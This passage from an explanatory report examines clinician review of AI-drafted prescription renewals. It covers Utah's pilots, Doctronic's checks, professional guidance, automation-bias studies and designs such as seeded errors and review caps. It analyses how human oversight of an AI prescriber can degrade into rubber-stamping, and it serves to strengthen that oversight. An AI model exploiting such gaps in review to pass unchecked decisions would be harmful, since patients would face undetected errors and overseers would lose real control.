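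The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents the US boards that license physicians, comes closest to describing what a reviewer must do. Its *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) states that a physician who follows an AI's recommendation should be able to give a reason for doing so. Merely carrying out the recommendation may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. If an algorithm is too complex to explain step by step, the physician must still offer a reasonable interpretation of its output. Failing to apply human judgement to any output violates the physician's professional duties, so on this view signing without thinking is a breach even when the prescription is correct.

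The policy expects some record of how the physician used the AI's output in every case, but it asks for a documented reason only when the physician departs from the AI's advice. This is a flaw in high-volume review because approving takes less writing than refusing, which gives a tired reviewer a reason to approve. Asking for one line of reasoning either way would remove the difference. The policy also predates the Utah pilots and mostly treats AI as decision support. FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026) announces a workgroup that will draft recommendations or model guidelines, with an emphasis on tools that work with little or no direct physician supervision.

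The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US physicians, is more concerned with who directs the AI. Henry (2026), in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, reports that delegates in June told the association to seek laws on autonomous and semi-autonomous tools, including those that prescribe. These tools would have to work within a physician-led team, under the treating physician's direction. Read strictly, that excludes oversight by a company physician who has never met the patient, but it does not rule out autonomous tools altogether. At the same meeting, the AMA took a stricter position on insurers, opposing the use of AI as a substitute for physician review of coverage decisions.

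The American College of Physicians (2026) asks for more than the AMA on renewals. It objects to any system that approves renewals without physician review at the time, and it urges Utah's board to oppose the change until independently validated evidence shows that it is safe.

The World Health Organization's (WHO) 2021 guidance, as reproduced by the Asian Development Bank (ADB), sets out the broad principle that humans should remain in control of health-care systems and medical decisions. The longer wording of this principle, reissued in 2022 by a focus group of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, calls for "full control". ITU (2022) nevertheless lets the amount of oversight vary with the risk, as long as it is always meaningful and a clinician can override the AI. It suggests that software rank several options instead of offering a single decision. It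 also describes a "human warranty", which is closer to supervising a programme than to reviewing each patient, because professionals, patients and designers together choose the points at which people will supervise an algorithm, before and after release.

All of these bodies want someone to be able to overrule the AI, but none of their texts sets a minimum review time or the share of errors reviewers should catch.

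### Does review make AI prescribing as safe as a clinician's own?

The Utah officials' reply to the board depends on an argument that they did not spell out. If a clinician reviews every decision, the argument goes, the prescriptions that go out are as safe as those the clinician would have written alone. That needs four premises:

1. The reviewer has the information needed to judge the case.
2. The reviewer forms an independent judgement.
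3. The reviewer has the time and the authority to refuse.
4. The reviewer does not make the same mistakes as the AI.

A reviewer with full information, independence, time and authority would reach the same decision as when working alone. Mistakes the reviewer shares with the AI would then not affect a comparison between AI-assisted prescribing and the clinician prescribing alone, since the clinician would have made them anyway. Real reviewers have these things only in part. They can catch some of the AI's errors, but not those they are unable to recognize.

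Reviews of renewals are weakest in the information they rely on, because a reviewer may see little beyond what the AI has collected. If the woman does not mention her ibuprofen, the physician will see no reason in the draft to hesitate. According to the minutes of a board meeting, Alan Smith, who chairs Utah's board, told colleagues that the AI's interpretation can be only as good as the information it receives, and that patients leave things out, intentionally or not.

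Patients also leave things out when they talk to doctors. The Utah Department of Commerce can also argue that the AI must ask about new side effects and check interactions, allergies and continued benefit at every renewal, which is probably more than a covering clinician does when working through a queue of requests. This argument is weaker for a patient whose own doctor has her full record and would have noticed that her kidney test was a year old. Doctronic's reviewers wanted more information in 9% of the renewals that the AI recommended, so they do notice when an expected item such as a laboratory result is missing. But they would see no sign that a patient had failed to mention a painkiller.

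It is difficult for clinicians to review a recommendation independently once they have seen the AI's answer. The American College of Physicians worries that clinicians will trust an algorithm's recommendations and defaults too much. WHO's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024), its guidance on large generative models, lists both automation bias and the loss of professional skills as risks in clinical care. Each could worsen the other, because a physician who has only approved drafts for years may be less able to judge them independently.

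A clinician renewing a prescription without AI sees last year's prescription and already leans towards repeating it, so an AI's recommendation to renew may add only a little to that tendency. An AI draft can also improve the decision by showing the reviewer a drug interaction they would have forgotten. Experiments are needed to find out how often clinicians accept wrong advice.

Clinician review assumes that the reviewer has enough time, and this is the assumption an institution can most easily undermine. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, wrote to the FSMB in July with ten other organisations, warning that institutions press professionals to approve AI outputs quickly, especially where volumes are high, until supervision becomes a rubber stamp. A physician who clears 200 drafts in a four-hour session has 72 seconds for each. Defenders of review can answer that most renewals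 are simple and that the AI has already gathered the facts, which leaves more time for the difficult ones. But the reviewer must be able to tell which renewals are difficult, and the apixaban renewal is a difficult one that looks easy.

A reviewer's authority depends partly on who pays them. In Utah the company employs the physician whose name goes on the refills. That physician keeps an independent licence and can refuse anything, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating fewer cases. But the company must reach a set rate of agreement between the AI and its reviewers before it may move to lighter review, so every refusal by its own physician counts against it. This doesn't mean that any reviewer has given way to the incentive to agree with the AI, but paying reviewers through someone other than the company would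 remove that incentive.

The last premise, that the clinician and the AI err differently, holds for only some errors. A physician will probably spot a misread label that turns 5 mg into 50 mg, and the AI will not skip the allergy question out of fatigue or haste. But both work from the same record and the same patient account, so they are much more likely to make the same error when the dispensing record is missing a fact or the patient's story is typical but wrong. Review therefore helps most with errors of reading and copying, and least with the outdated or incomplete information that makes renewals risky.

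### Counting the errors that get through

Some invented numbers show how the AI's accuracy and the reviewer's vigilance combine. Suppose that an AI drafts 1,000 prescriptions, 30 of them wrong, and that reviewers catch 60% of the errors. They stop 18, and 12 reach patients. A better AI then halves the errors to 15. Reviewers trust it more and catch only 30%, so on average 10.5 errors pass. The general formula is:

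errors passed = drafts × error rate × share missed

This gives 1,000 × 0.03 × 0.40 = 12 for the original AI and 1,000 × 0.015 × 0.70 = 10.5 for the better one.

| | Errors in 1,000 drafts | Share caught | Errors caught | Errors passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original AI | 30 | 60% | 18 | 12 |
| Better AI, same vigilance | 15 | 60% | 9 | 6 |
| Better AI, more trust | 15 | 30% | 4.5 | 10.5 |

The AI made half as many errors, but the risk to patients fell by only an eighth because reviewers became less alert. If they had stayed as alert as before, the risk would have halved. If their catch rate had dropped below 20%, patients would have been worse off than with the original AI, because more than 12 of the 15 errors would have reached them, compared with 12 before.

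The same figures show why companies want to cut back review. Reviewers read about 56 drafts for every error they stopped with the original AI, but about 222 when the AI was better and reviewers were laxer. A company can reasonably ask whether that is a good use of physicians' time. Instead of cutting review, it could find out why the catch rate fell. Reviewers' trust in the AI may be only part of the reason. Developers are likely to remove obvious errors before subtle ones. The remaining errors are harder to spot, so the share caught could fall even if reviewers tried as hard as before.

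Some errors are impossible for any reviewer to catch. If 12 of the original 30 came from facts that nobody had recorded, such as the shop-bought ibuprofen, a perfect reviewer would also have caught only 18. More careful reading would then not raise the 60% catch rate, because the missed errors came from missing information.

The formula gives every error the same weight, although 12 prescriptions with the wrong duration matter less than 10 that include two anticoagulant overdoses. Utah's process considers severity to some extent, because reviewers use an established scoring procedure to assess a case's risk when the AI and the physician disagree. But an error that both miss produces no disagreement, so it isn't scored.

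The formula also leaves out correct drafts that reviewers wrongly refuse. If they refuse 2% of the 970 correct drafts from the original AI, about 19 patients wait for a medicine they should have had, which is more than the 12 who receive a wrong prescription. Whether that is a good trade depends on the drug. Two weeks without a mild acne cream does little harm, but a few days without apixaban can lead to a stroke. Requests that the AI wrongly turns down are also missing from the count because they never become drafts.

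An answer of 12 or 10.5 doesn't show whether AI with review is as safe as a clinician's own prescribing. That comparison would require counting the same kinds of error in renewals that clinicians handle alone for similar patients.

### Designs that make review more than a signature

One way to keep the review independent is for the physician to read the request and record a decision before seeing the AI's. If the two decisions differ, the physician looks at the case again. This takes up most of the time the AI was meant to save, so an institution might do it for a random tenth of cases. The review is still not fully independent if the physician reads a summary the AI wrote, because the AI has already selected which facts to include. Article 14, the FSMB's 2024 policy and the oversight rules on the Utah office's FAQ page do not require physicians to decide first.

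Showing clinicians the evidence has more official support. Article 14 will require that overseers can interpret a high-risk system's output. In the United States, the FDA exempts software from device regulation on the condition that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, but this is not a requirement for everyone who prescribes with AI. AMA policy, as Henry describes it, favours showing physicians the data sources behind a recommendation and how the evidence was graded. For a renewal, the most useful display may be a list of what is missing or old, such as "last kidney test 12 months ago; patient not asked about painkillers". A fluent argument for renewing could easily make the reviewer less careful.

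Seeding known errors means adding invented cases with deliberate mistakes to the reviewer's queue. One might be a fictional patient who takes apixaban and has started ibuprofen. The software records whether the physician refuses the draft, and it must block the order if the physician does not. Airport security software similarly inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags.

Seeding known errors is the most direct way to measure the share that reviewers miss, because there is otherwise no list of the errors they overlooked. If a reviewer catches 12 of only 20 seeded errors, the true catch rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 39% to 78%. A few hundred seeded errors would give a useful figure, and they would need to include errors of omission as well as obvious overdoses. As far as Article 14, the FSMB policy and Utah's FAQ page are concerned, seeding remains a proposal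 for prescribing.

Two sets of rules provide for a second reviewer. The EU will require one for biometric identification from December 2027, but Article 14 has no equivalent requirement for medicine. In Utah's pilots where an AI diagnoses and treats a narrow set of conditions, such as Nolla's for acne, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires two independent Utah-licensed physicians to approve every prescription in the opening stage. Renewal pilots need only one. If two reviewers each independently caught 60% of the original AI's 30 errors, an average of 4.8 would pass, compared with 12 for a single reviewer. If those 12 came from facts missing from the record, the second reviewer would miss them too. Two physicians who both see the AI's answer first may also make the same mistakes, so a second reviewer helps most when neither knows what the other or the AI decided.

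Records of when clinicians disagree with the AI would help outsiders judge whether a review is real. Public Citizen and its co-signatories want medical boards to require documentation of when clinicians intervene in, override or reject AI outputs. A very low override rate could come from an excellent AI or an inattentive physician, and deliberately inserting errors to see whether the physician catches them would help tell which. A resolution that the AMA (2026) received in April proposes regular physician-led meetings, perhaps weekly or monthly, to review the outcomes of all patients whose care involved AI recommendations. These meetings could find harms that reviewers missed, but only after the patients had been treated.

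Limits on how many AI drafts a physician may approve would protect the review time that every other design depends on. US federal laboratory rules forbid one person to examine more than 100 cell slides in 24 hours, because tired examiners miss cancers. Neither Article 14 nor the FSMB policy sets a comparable cap for physicians approving AI drafts, and Utah's FAQ page lists none. A cap is easy to enforce, since the software already records how many drafts each physician has opened and for how long. Queues would lengthen when requests exceeded reviewers' capacity, so a programme that adopted a cap would need spare physicians or a way to review anticoagulants before skin creams.

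## How well clinicians catch wrong AI advice

The number of AI errors that reach patients depends on the share that reviewers miss. The calculation in the previous section used invented figures for that share, but researchers have measured it in several settings, most of them quite different from a physician reviewing renewal drafts. They have studied medical students with prescribing alerts, physicians solving written cases with a chatbot, pharmacists checking prescriptions, and clinicians treating patients in Nairobi.

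Reviewers can trust the AI too much or too little. For the woman on apixaban, the AI might propose the wrong dose and the physician might sign it. Or the AI might recommend renewal without mentioning that her kidney test is a year old, and the physician might not look for a newer one. Both are forms of automation bias. The physician might also dismiss a correct warning about the ibuprofen after a morning of pointless ones. This is nearly the opposite mistake, so making reviewers more sceptical could help them reject bad advice but also lead them to dismiss more good warnings.

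### Prescribing with faulty alerts

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degrees to prescribe for nine fictional patients on a simulated system. Each patient's list included one medicine that the patient should not have. In three scenarios the software correctly warned about that medicine. In three others it gave no warning about it and raised a false alarm about a safe one. The last three had no alerts, and the students knew they had to check for themselves. They could open a standard drug reference at any point, and the researchers told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and to always double-check.

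| Share of scenarios in which students | No alerts | Correct alerts | Faulty alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out a safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts cut the share of dangerous medicines that students missed from about half to one in twelve. With faulty alerts, students missed more than three-quarters of them, although they had the same kind of patient notes and the same drug reference as when they worked without alerts. Some students who would have found the error alone had evidently relied on the software to check for them. False alarms also led students to withhold a medicine the patient needed in nearly two-thirds of cases. A physician who refused apixaban because of a mistaken warning would make the same error.

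The figures allow a rough estimate of how unreliable the alerts could be and still help. If the software failed to flag a fraction *x* of the dangerous medicines, the students would miss 8.3% of those it flagged and 77.8% of those it did not:

share missed = 8.3% × (1 − *x*) + 77.8% × *x*

This equals the 49.1% that students missed without alerts when *x* is about 0.59. So even software that overlooked half of the errors would have helped students find slightly more of them, on average. The estimate ignores false alarms and assumes that students would keep trusting software that failed so often. But it shows how a tool can improve the average and still make things worse for patients whose problem the software misses.

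The experiment is limited because the students were inexperienced, nobody could come to harm, and half of the scenarios with alerts had faulty ones. Lyell and colleagues warn that the size of the effect will differ in real clinics.

*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease, cites some evidence from practice, a study of electrocardiograms that a machine had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation. According to the article, clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% the mistake led to unnecessary treatment with anticoagulants and heart-rhythm drugs.

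### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue sets in when clinicians see so many unimportant warnings that they stop paying attention to any of them. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* explains that repeated false alarms make dismissal a habit, so clinicians dismiss genuine warnings too. The article cites reductions in hospital medication errors of as much as 81% from alerts, but also override rates that can exceed 90%.

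Override rates vary widely between hospitals. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, physicians at a tertiary hospital overrode 6,551 of 7,098 interaction alerts (92%), on orders that the study dates to 2000. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists’ Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* reports that, in a sample of 46,212 medication alerts from Saudi Arabia, physicians overrode 22% in the emergency department, 26% on the wards and 29% in outpatient clinics. The same study reports rates of 49% to 96% in other recent work.

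Clinicians seem more likely to dismiss a warning about a type of drug the patient has taken before. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings from 2020 to 2024 about painkillers in the same class as ibuprofen, for patients whose genes make them slow to break down some of these drugs. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%. They overrode 60% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, and about 4% of the remaining alerts, calculated from the study's table. Emergency doctors overrode 4% of their alerts, while family and internal medicine doctors overrode 52%.

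Some of Lyell's students who overrode a correct alert said they did so because the dose was the patient's usual one. At the tertiary hospital, physicians justified about a quarter of their overrides by saying that the patient had already tolerated the combination. That can be a sound reason, because someone who has taken two drugs together for years without trouble is probably at lower risk than someone starting them. But every renewal is for a familiar drug, so a reviewer can always give this reason, even for a woman who has long taken apixaban but has just started ibuprofen.

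A high override rate doesn't prove that clinicians are careless. If nine in ten alerts are pointless, overriding 90% of them could be right. The reasons physicians record are of limited help in judging this. At the tertiary hospital, physicians said they would monitor the patient for a third of overrides and adjust the dose for 27%, and they gave no reason for 13%. These reasons don't show whether the physicians did what they said. To find out how many overrides were justified, someone independent has to review each case, as a panel of doctors did for 1,000 AI warnings in the Kenyan trial below.

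### Physicians given wrong answers by a chatbot

A language model can give a full diagnosis with reasons, while an alert gives a line of text. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, it is plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias worse, but the studies the review identified had not tested this directly.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 that tested how physicians respond to wrong AI answers. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists long shifts and overconfidence in technology among the reasons to expect physicians to accept such answers uncritically. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o)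 if they wished. One group received answers without errors, while the other received answers into which the researchers had put serious errors for three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, about 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, and the group with flawed answers scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

The size of the gap is less certain. Patel, in a newsletter on health-care innovation, reports average scores of 73.3% and 84.9%, a difference of 11.6 points, but states the difference as 14 points. The larger figure may come from a statistical adjustment. Both figures probably understate the effect of wrong advice, because the flawed group received sound advice on three of its six cases. If the two groups did equally well on those, the gap on the other three was about twice as large.

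Both groups had AI advice, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that allows that comparison. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, and wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were unaided.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied mistakes an AI made itself rather than planted errors. The researchers built CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites its sources. Forty-six physicians in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw CORA's answer, rated whether each cited source supported it, and could change their own answer. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736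 decisions, physicians changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

Physicians were more likely to reject CORA's mistakes when they thought its citations did not support it. In 48 cases a physician was right and CORA was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer in 31 of them. Physicians did so in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought that none of the sources supported CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought that at least one did. The obvious explanation is that the citations persuaded them, but the researchers did not assign citations at random, and physicians who already doubted their own answers may have read the sources more generously. In 61 of the 171 cases where the physicians were wrong and CORA was right, they did not end up with the right answer.

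These physicians had recorded a decision before seeing CORA's, one of the designs discussed in the previous section for keeping review independent. They still gave up about a third of their correct answers when CORA disagreed. Without a comparison group that saw CORA's answer first, there is no way to tell how much the design helped.

Earlier trials found that physicians often gain little from using a good model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked on written cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Physicians using the model may not have asked it the right questions, which is different from rejecting a correct answer. In a later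 trial on treatment decisions, according to *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, physicians with the model did better than those without it, but no better than the model alone.

Reviewers may also be unsure what the right answer is. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), clinicians working without AI chose an optimal treatment in 47.1% of 225 decisions about complex sepsis cases, judged against a panel of five experts. They chose an average of 7.7 different treatments for each case. Renewing a stable medicine is usually much simpler than treating sepsis, but in harder cases a physician who overrules the AI could easily make the prescription worse.

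### Pharmacists working with a language model

Two studies of pharmacists more closely match the job of checking a prescription. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) had two junior pharmacists at a Shanghai hospital check 213 outpatient prescriptions. One pharmacist checked each prescription alone, and the other checked it with warnings from a language model that ran on the hospital's own servers. Senior pharmacists had independently judged 62 of the prescriptions to be faulty. Working alone, the junior pharmacists found 34 of these, or 55%. With the model they found 61, or 98%, and the average time per prescription fell from 2.33 minutes to 1.12.

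The model had flagged all 62 faulty prescriptions, plus 15 sound ones. The pharmacists dismissed ten of the false alarms and accepted five, and they also dismissed one genuine warning. Because the model missed nothing, the study could not test whether a pharmacist would notice an error that the model had passed. A pharmacist who read only the flagged prescriptions and ignored the other 136 would have achieved the same result. Liu and colleagues recognise this risk and recommend periodic audits of the prescriptions that the AI does not flag. Their sample also contained no clinically significant drug interactions, and the model had no access to kidney function or earlier medicines, so it could not have caught a case like the apixaban renewal.

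The sample also had an unusually high error rate, at 29%. Liu and colleagues calculate that about 53% of the model's warnings would be correct if 10% of prescriptions contained errors, and 35% if 5% did, compared with about 80% in their sample. The study of a rural pharmacy in the first section found errors in roughly one prescription in ten, so a pharmacist in a similar place could expect nearly half of the warnings to be false. Software that pharmacists trust where errors are common could therefore cause alert fatigue where errors are rarer.

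*Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Singapore study that used 40 complicated fictional cases containing 91 prescribing errors. Six pharmacists reviewed some cases alone and others with notes from the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They correctly identified 61% of the errors with the model and 46% without it. With so few pharmacists, that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.38). Of the errors that could cause serious harm, pharmacists with the model caught 66%, and the model alone caught 52%.

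The pharmacists' accuracy on unsuitable dosing fell from 52% to 43% when they used the model. Ong and colleagues point out that the model had learned from general material, not from curated or current dosing guidelines, and that other researchers have found that inaccurate AI predictions harm radiologists' performance. For a physician checking an anticoagulant, the dose matters most, so an average gain across all kinds of error would not make up for lower accuracy on dosing.

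### AI advice during real visits

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma see patients on their own. Its electronic records include AI Consult, a tool Penda built using a model from OpenAI. The tool reads what the clinician enters during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal with advice. The clinician doesn't have to ask for the advice and can ignore it.

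*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics and reports 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had a language-model tool. OpenAI was a partner in the study. Penda had previously tried rule-based reminders and a first version of the tool, which it then redesigned to step in at key decisions without causing alert fatigue.

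In a later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failures within 14 days, such as a return visit with the same symptoms, unplanned emergency care or a missed diagnosis, occurred in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Detecting modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths would have taken more than 100,000 patients.

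A panel of six family physicians assessed notes from 2,000 visits and more often found the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had AI Consult. This finding is apparently the basis for the headline of NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). But clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so some of the improvement may only be better writing. The trial found no difference in how often clinicians with and without the tool prescribed antibiotics correctly.

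Some warnings helped. A clinical officer at Penda told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool led her to refer an infant with a heart murmur whom she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. But clinicians often did not fully follow the tool's advice. The expert panel examined 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged the clinician's decision about the advice unjustified in 716.

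Those 716 could include some clinicians who followed advice they should have rejected. Even if all 195 who followed it fully were wrong to do so, 521 of the 805 clinicians (65%) who followed it partly or not at all would still have made unjustified decisions. Clinicians may have had reasons that were not recorded, such as a patient who could not afford a test. Still, failing to act on good advice was much more common here than following bad advice, because so little of the advice was bad.

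Lyell's students overrode only 8.3% of correct alerts. Their system made them respond to each alert by removing the medicine or giving a reason to keep it, whereas Penda's clinicians could continue without responding. Forcing a response probably explains some of the difference, although the students were also in an experiment and dealing with clear-cut errors. The students also obeyed most of the false alarms, so an institution that makes its warnings hard to ignore needs to be fairly sure they are right.

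In another trial, reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers looked for signs of copying by trying to tell from the clinical notes which doctors had received the chatbot's help. They did little better than chance. This suggests that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot wholesale, but it doesn't establish that they would have caught a wrong recommendation.

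### What helps reviewers

| Failure | How often it happened | What seems to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting wrong advice | Lyell: 64% of faulty-alert scenarios. Chanda: 17 of 48 cases. Liu: 5 of 15 false alarms. | More experience; a rating of each answer by other models |
| Missing what the software did not flag | Lyell: 78%, against 49% without alerts | Better detection by the software, but none of these studies showed that a change in the reviewer's task helped |
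| Ignoring a correct warning | Lyell: 8%. Liu: 1 of 62. Agweyu: at least 65% of the cases in which clinicians did not fully follow the advice were unjustified. | Probably fewer false alarms and alerts that need a response |

Experience partly protects clinicians from wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the very experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Senior reviewers are therefore a better choice than junior ones, but even they misjudged more than half of the mammograms that had wrong suggestions.

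**Training** has a weaker record. The physicians in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning about AI and were still vulnerable to wrong advice. Because both groups had taken the course, the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it. Lyell and colleagues reviewed earlier attempts, including training people about automation bias, prompting them to verify and letting them experience automation failures, and concluded that these had little success. Some people look at the information that would reveal the error and still miss it. Training may do more to help physicians benefit from good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting this, though its own simulation of live AI advice also showed a sign of overreliance.

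Lyell and colleagues found that neither interruptions nor more complex cases increased automation bias, but this is weak evidence that workload doesn't matter. Students without alerts missed about as many errors in the simple scenarios as in the complex ones, so the complex ones may not have been much harder. After an interruption, students could still see the half-finished order on the screen and pick up where they had stopped. Most experiments also allow far more time per case than a renewal queue does. The Singapore pharmacists had an hour and a half for seven or eight cases, or about 12 minutes each, compared with 72 seconds in the previous section's example. Liu's pharmacists spent just over a minute per prescription, about the pace of a queue, but the model they used made no omissions.

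Explanations have mixed results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that showing reasons for an algorithm's decision does not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. CORA was right on 92.9% of questions when most of the physicians who rated its citations found a supporting source, and on 65.8% when they did not. Clinicians therefore have good reason to trust well-supported answers, which makes the wrong ones dangerous. This is a problem for rules, such as the FDA's exemption, that rely on reviewers being able to see the basis for a recommendation. A citation can show that apixaban prevents strokes in atrial fibrillation without showing that this patient should have it this week. None of these studies tested the previous section's alternative, which is to display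 what is missing from the record.

**A second opinion from other models** is the most promising remedy in these trials. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. The design partly resembles that of the Pakistani study, but one group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a coloured light with an accuracy rating from three language models of different families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning. The trial tested the two cues together, so it's unclear how much each contributed. The light also depends on the other models detecting the mistake, so it may well be green if the woman's ibuprofen is not in the record.

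Fewer false alarms would help keep reviewers' attention, and developers can sometimes achieve this with better reference material. When Liu and colleagues gave their model the relevant text from drug package inserts, the number of prescriptions for which it made a false statement fell from 42 to 10 out of 213. Ong and colleagues gave theirs drug monographs and hospital guidelines, but its accuracy barely changed (51% without them, 49% with them). An institution would have to test whether reference material helps its own system.

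### Reviewers who rarely see an error

Wrong advice was common in nearly all of these experiments. It accompanied three of six cases in Pakistan and 12 of 40 mammograms in the radiology experiment, and CORA was wrong on about one question in eight. Researchers need frequent errors to have enough to analyse. By contrast, a physician who reviews renewals from an AI that is nearly always right might approve hundreds of drafts between serious errors, and do so for a year.

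Lyell and colleagues cite research outside medicine in which people became more prone to automation bias as the automation became more accurate. None of the studies described here measured whether this happens to physicians over many months, or how quickly. The Kenyan trial enrolled patients for about 12 weeks and included no planted errors. Agweyu and colleagues say that long reliance on AI could erode clinicians' skills, but their trial was not designed to test this.

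When AI errors are rare, measuring how often reviewers catch them takes a lot of work. If an AI makes an error in one draft out of 200, estimating the reviewers' catch rate to within ten percentage points takes about 96 errors, or about 19,200 drafts. Someone else would also have to recheck every draft to find the errors the reviewers missed. Planting known errors in the queue would require far fewer drafts, but reviewers who know that errors have been planted may be more careful than usual.

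The written cases in these experiments generally included the facts reviewers needed to find the mistake, so the researchers could fairly count a miss as a lapse of attention or judgement. The results therefore do not apply to errors caused by missing information, such as when a patient's painkiller use goes unmentioned.

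## Limits on what the AI may prescribe, and when it must hand over to a person

Reviewers miss some of an AI's errors, and they cannot catch an error that arises because a fact was never recorded. Other safeguards act before there is a draft to review. Regulators and companies can limit the AI to a set list of medicines, exclude some patients, check who is asking and what a clinician last prescribed, and write rules that stop a case. They can also define when the AI, the patient or the pharmacist must hand the case to a person. If apixaban is not on the list, the 74-year-old woman's request goes to a clinician however tired the reviewers are, though she may wait longer for her medicine.

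### Doctronic's checks, in order

Doctronic's system works through five steps, which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy adopted in its October 2025 agreement with the company.

1. The patient opens a free account and proves their identity through an outside firm that meets a US federal standard for remote identity checks. This keeps one person from collecting refills through several accounts.
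2. The patient photographs an old prescription label or the pill bottle. The software matches the name to the verified identity and reads the medicine and dose.
3. The software looks up the patient's prescriptions in Surescripts. If it finds a newer one with a different dose or schedule, it sends the case to a provider licensed in Utah.
4. The AI questions the patient on eight subjects: the exact medicine and dose, the condition it treats, whether it is working, new side effects, other medicines and supplements, recent changes in health, allergies, and symptoms linked to the medicine or the condition. The questions on recent health include whether the patient has had the appropriate laboratory tests.
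5. The AI applies clinical guidelines, then approves the renewal or escalates it.

The first three steps establish that this person has had this prescription. They work well against fraud and copying errors, but they show little about whether the patient should still be taking the medicine. Checking that depends almost entirely on the questions, and the agreement leaves their wording to the company. Someone who thinks of ibuprofen as a painkiller might answer no to "Are you taking any other medicines?" A question that names ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin is harder to answer wrongly. The laboratory question has a different weakness, because a patient usually knows whether she had a blood test but not what it showed.

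If the software can't match the patient's name or read the label, it tells her that it cannot help and gives her an email address for technical support, without referring her to a clinician. A patient with a smudged label and two days of apixaban left needs a prescriber more urgently than technical support. The agreement lets patients ask for a physician at any point, but she would have to think to ask.

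### Fixed rules and the AI's own doubts

Some escalation triggers are fixed rules that people write in advance and ordinary code applies. For example, the software stops if a medicine is not on the formulary. Testers can run thousands of cases through such a rule and expect the same case to give the same result each time. But a fixed rule covers only the situations its writers thought of, and it works only when the software has the relevant information.

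Other triggers depend on the model's judgement that a case is too complex or that the patient's answers conflict. These can catch problems that no rule covers. If the woman mentions in passing that her gums bleed when she brushes her teeth, a model may connect that with apixaban even though she wasn't asked about her gums. But a model that misreads a case can also misjudge how certain its reading is. If it attributes the bleeding to a hard toothbrush, it won't hand the case over, and a patient who needed a physician's review won't get one.

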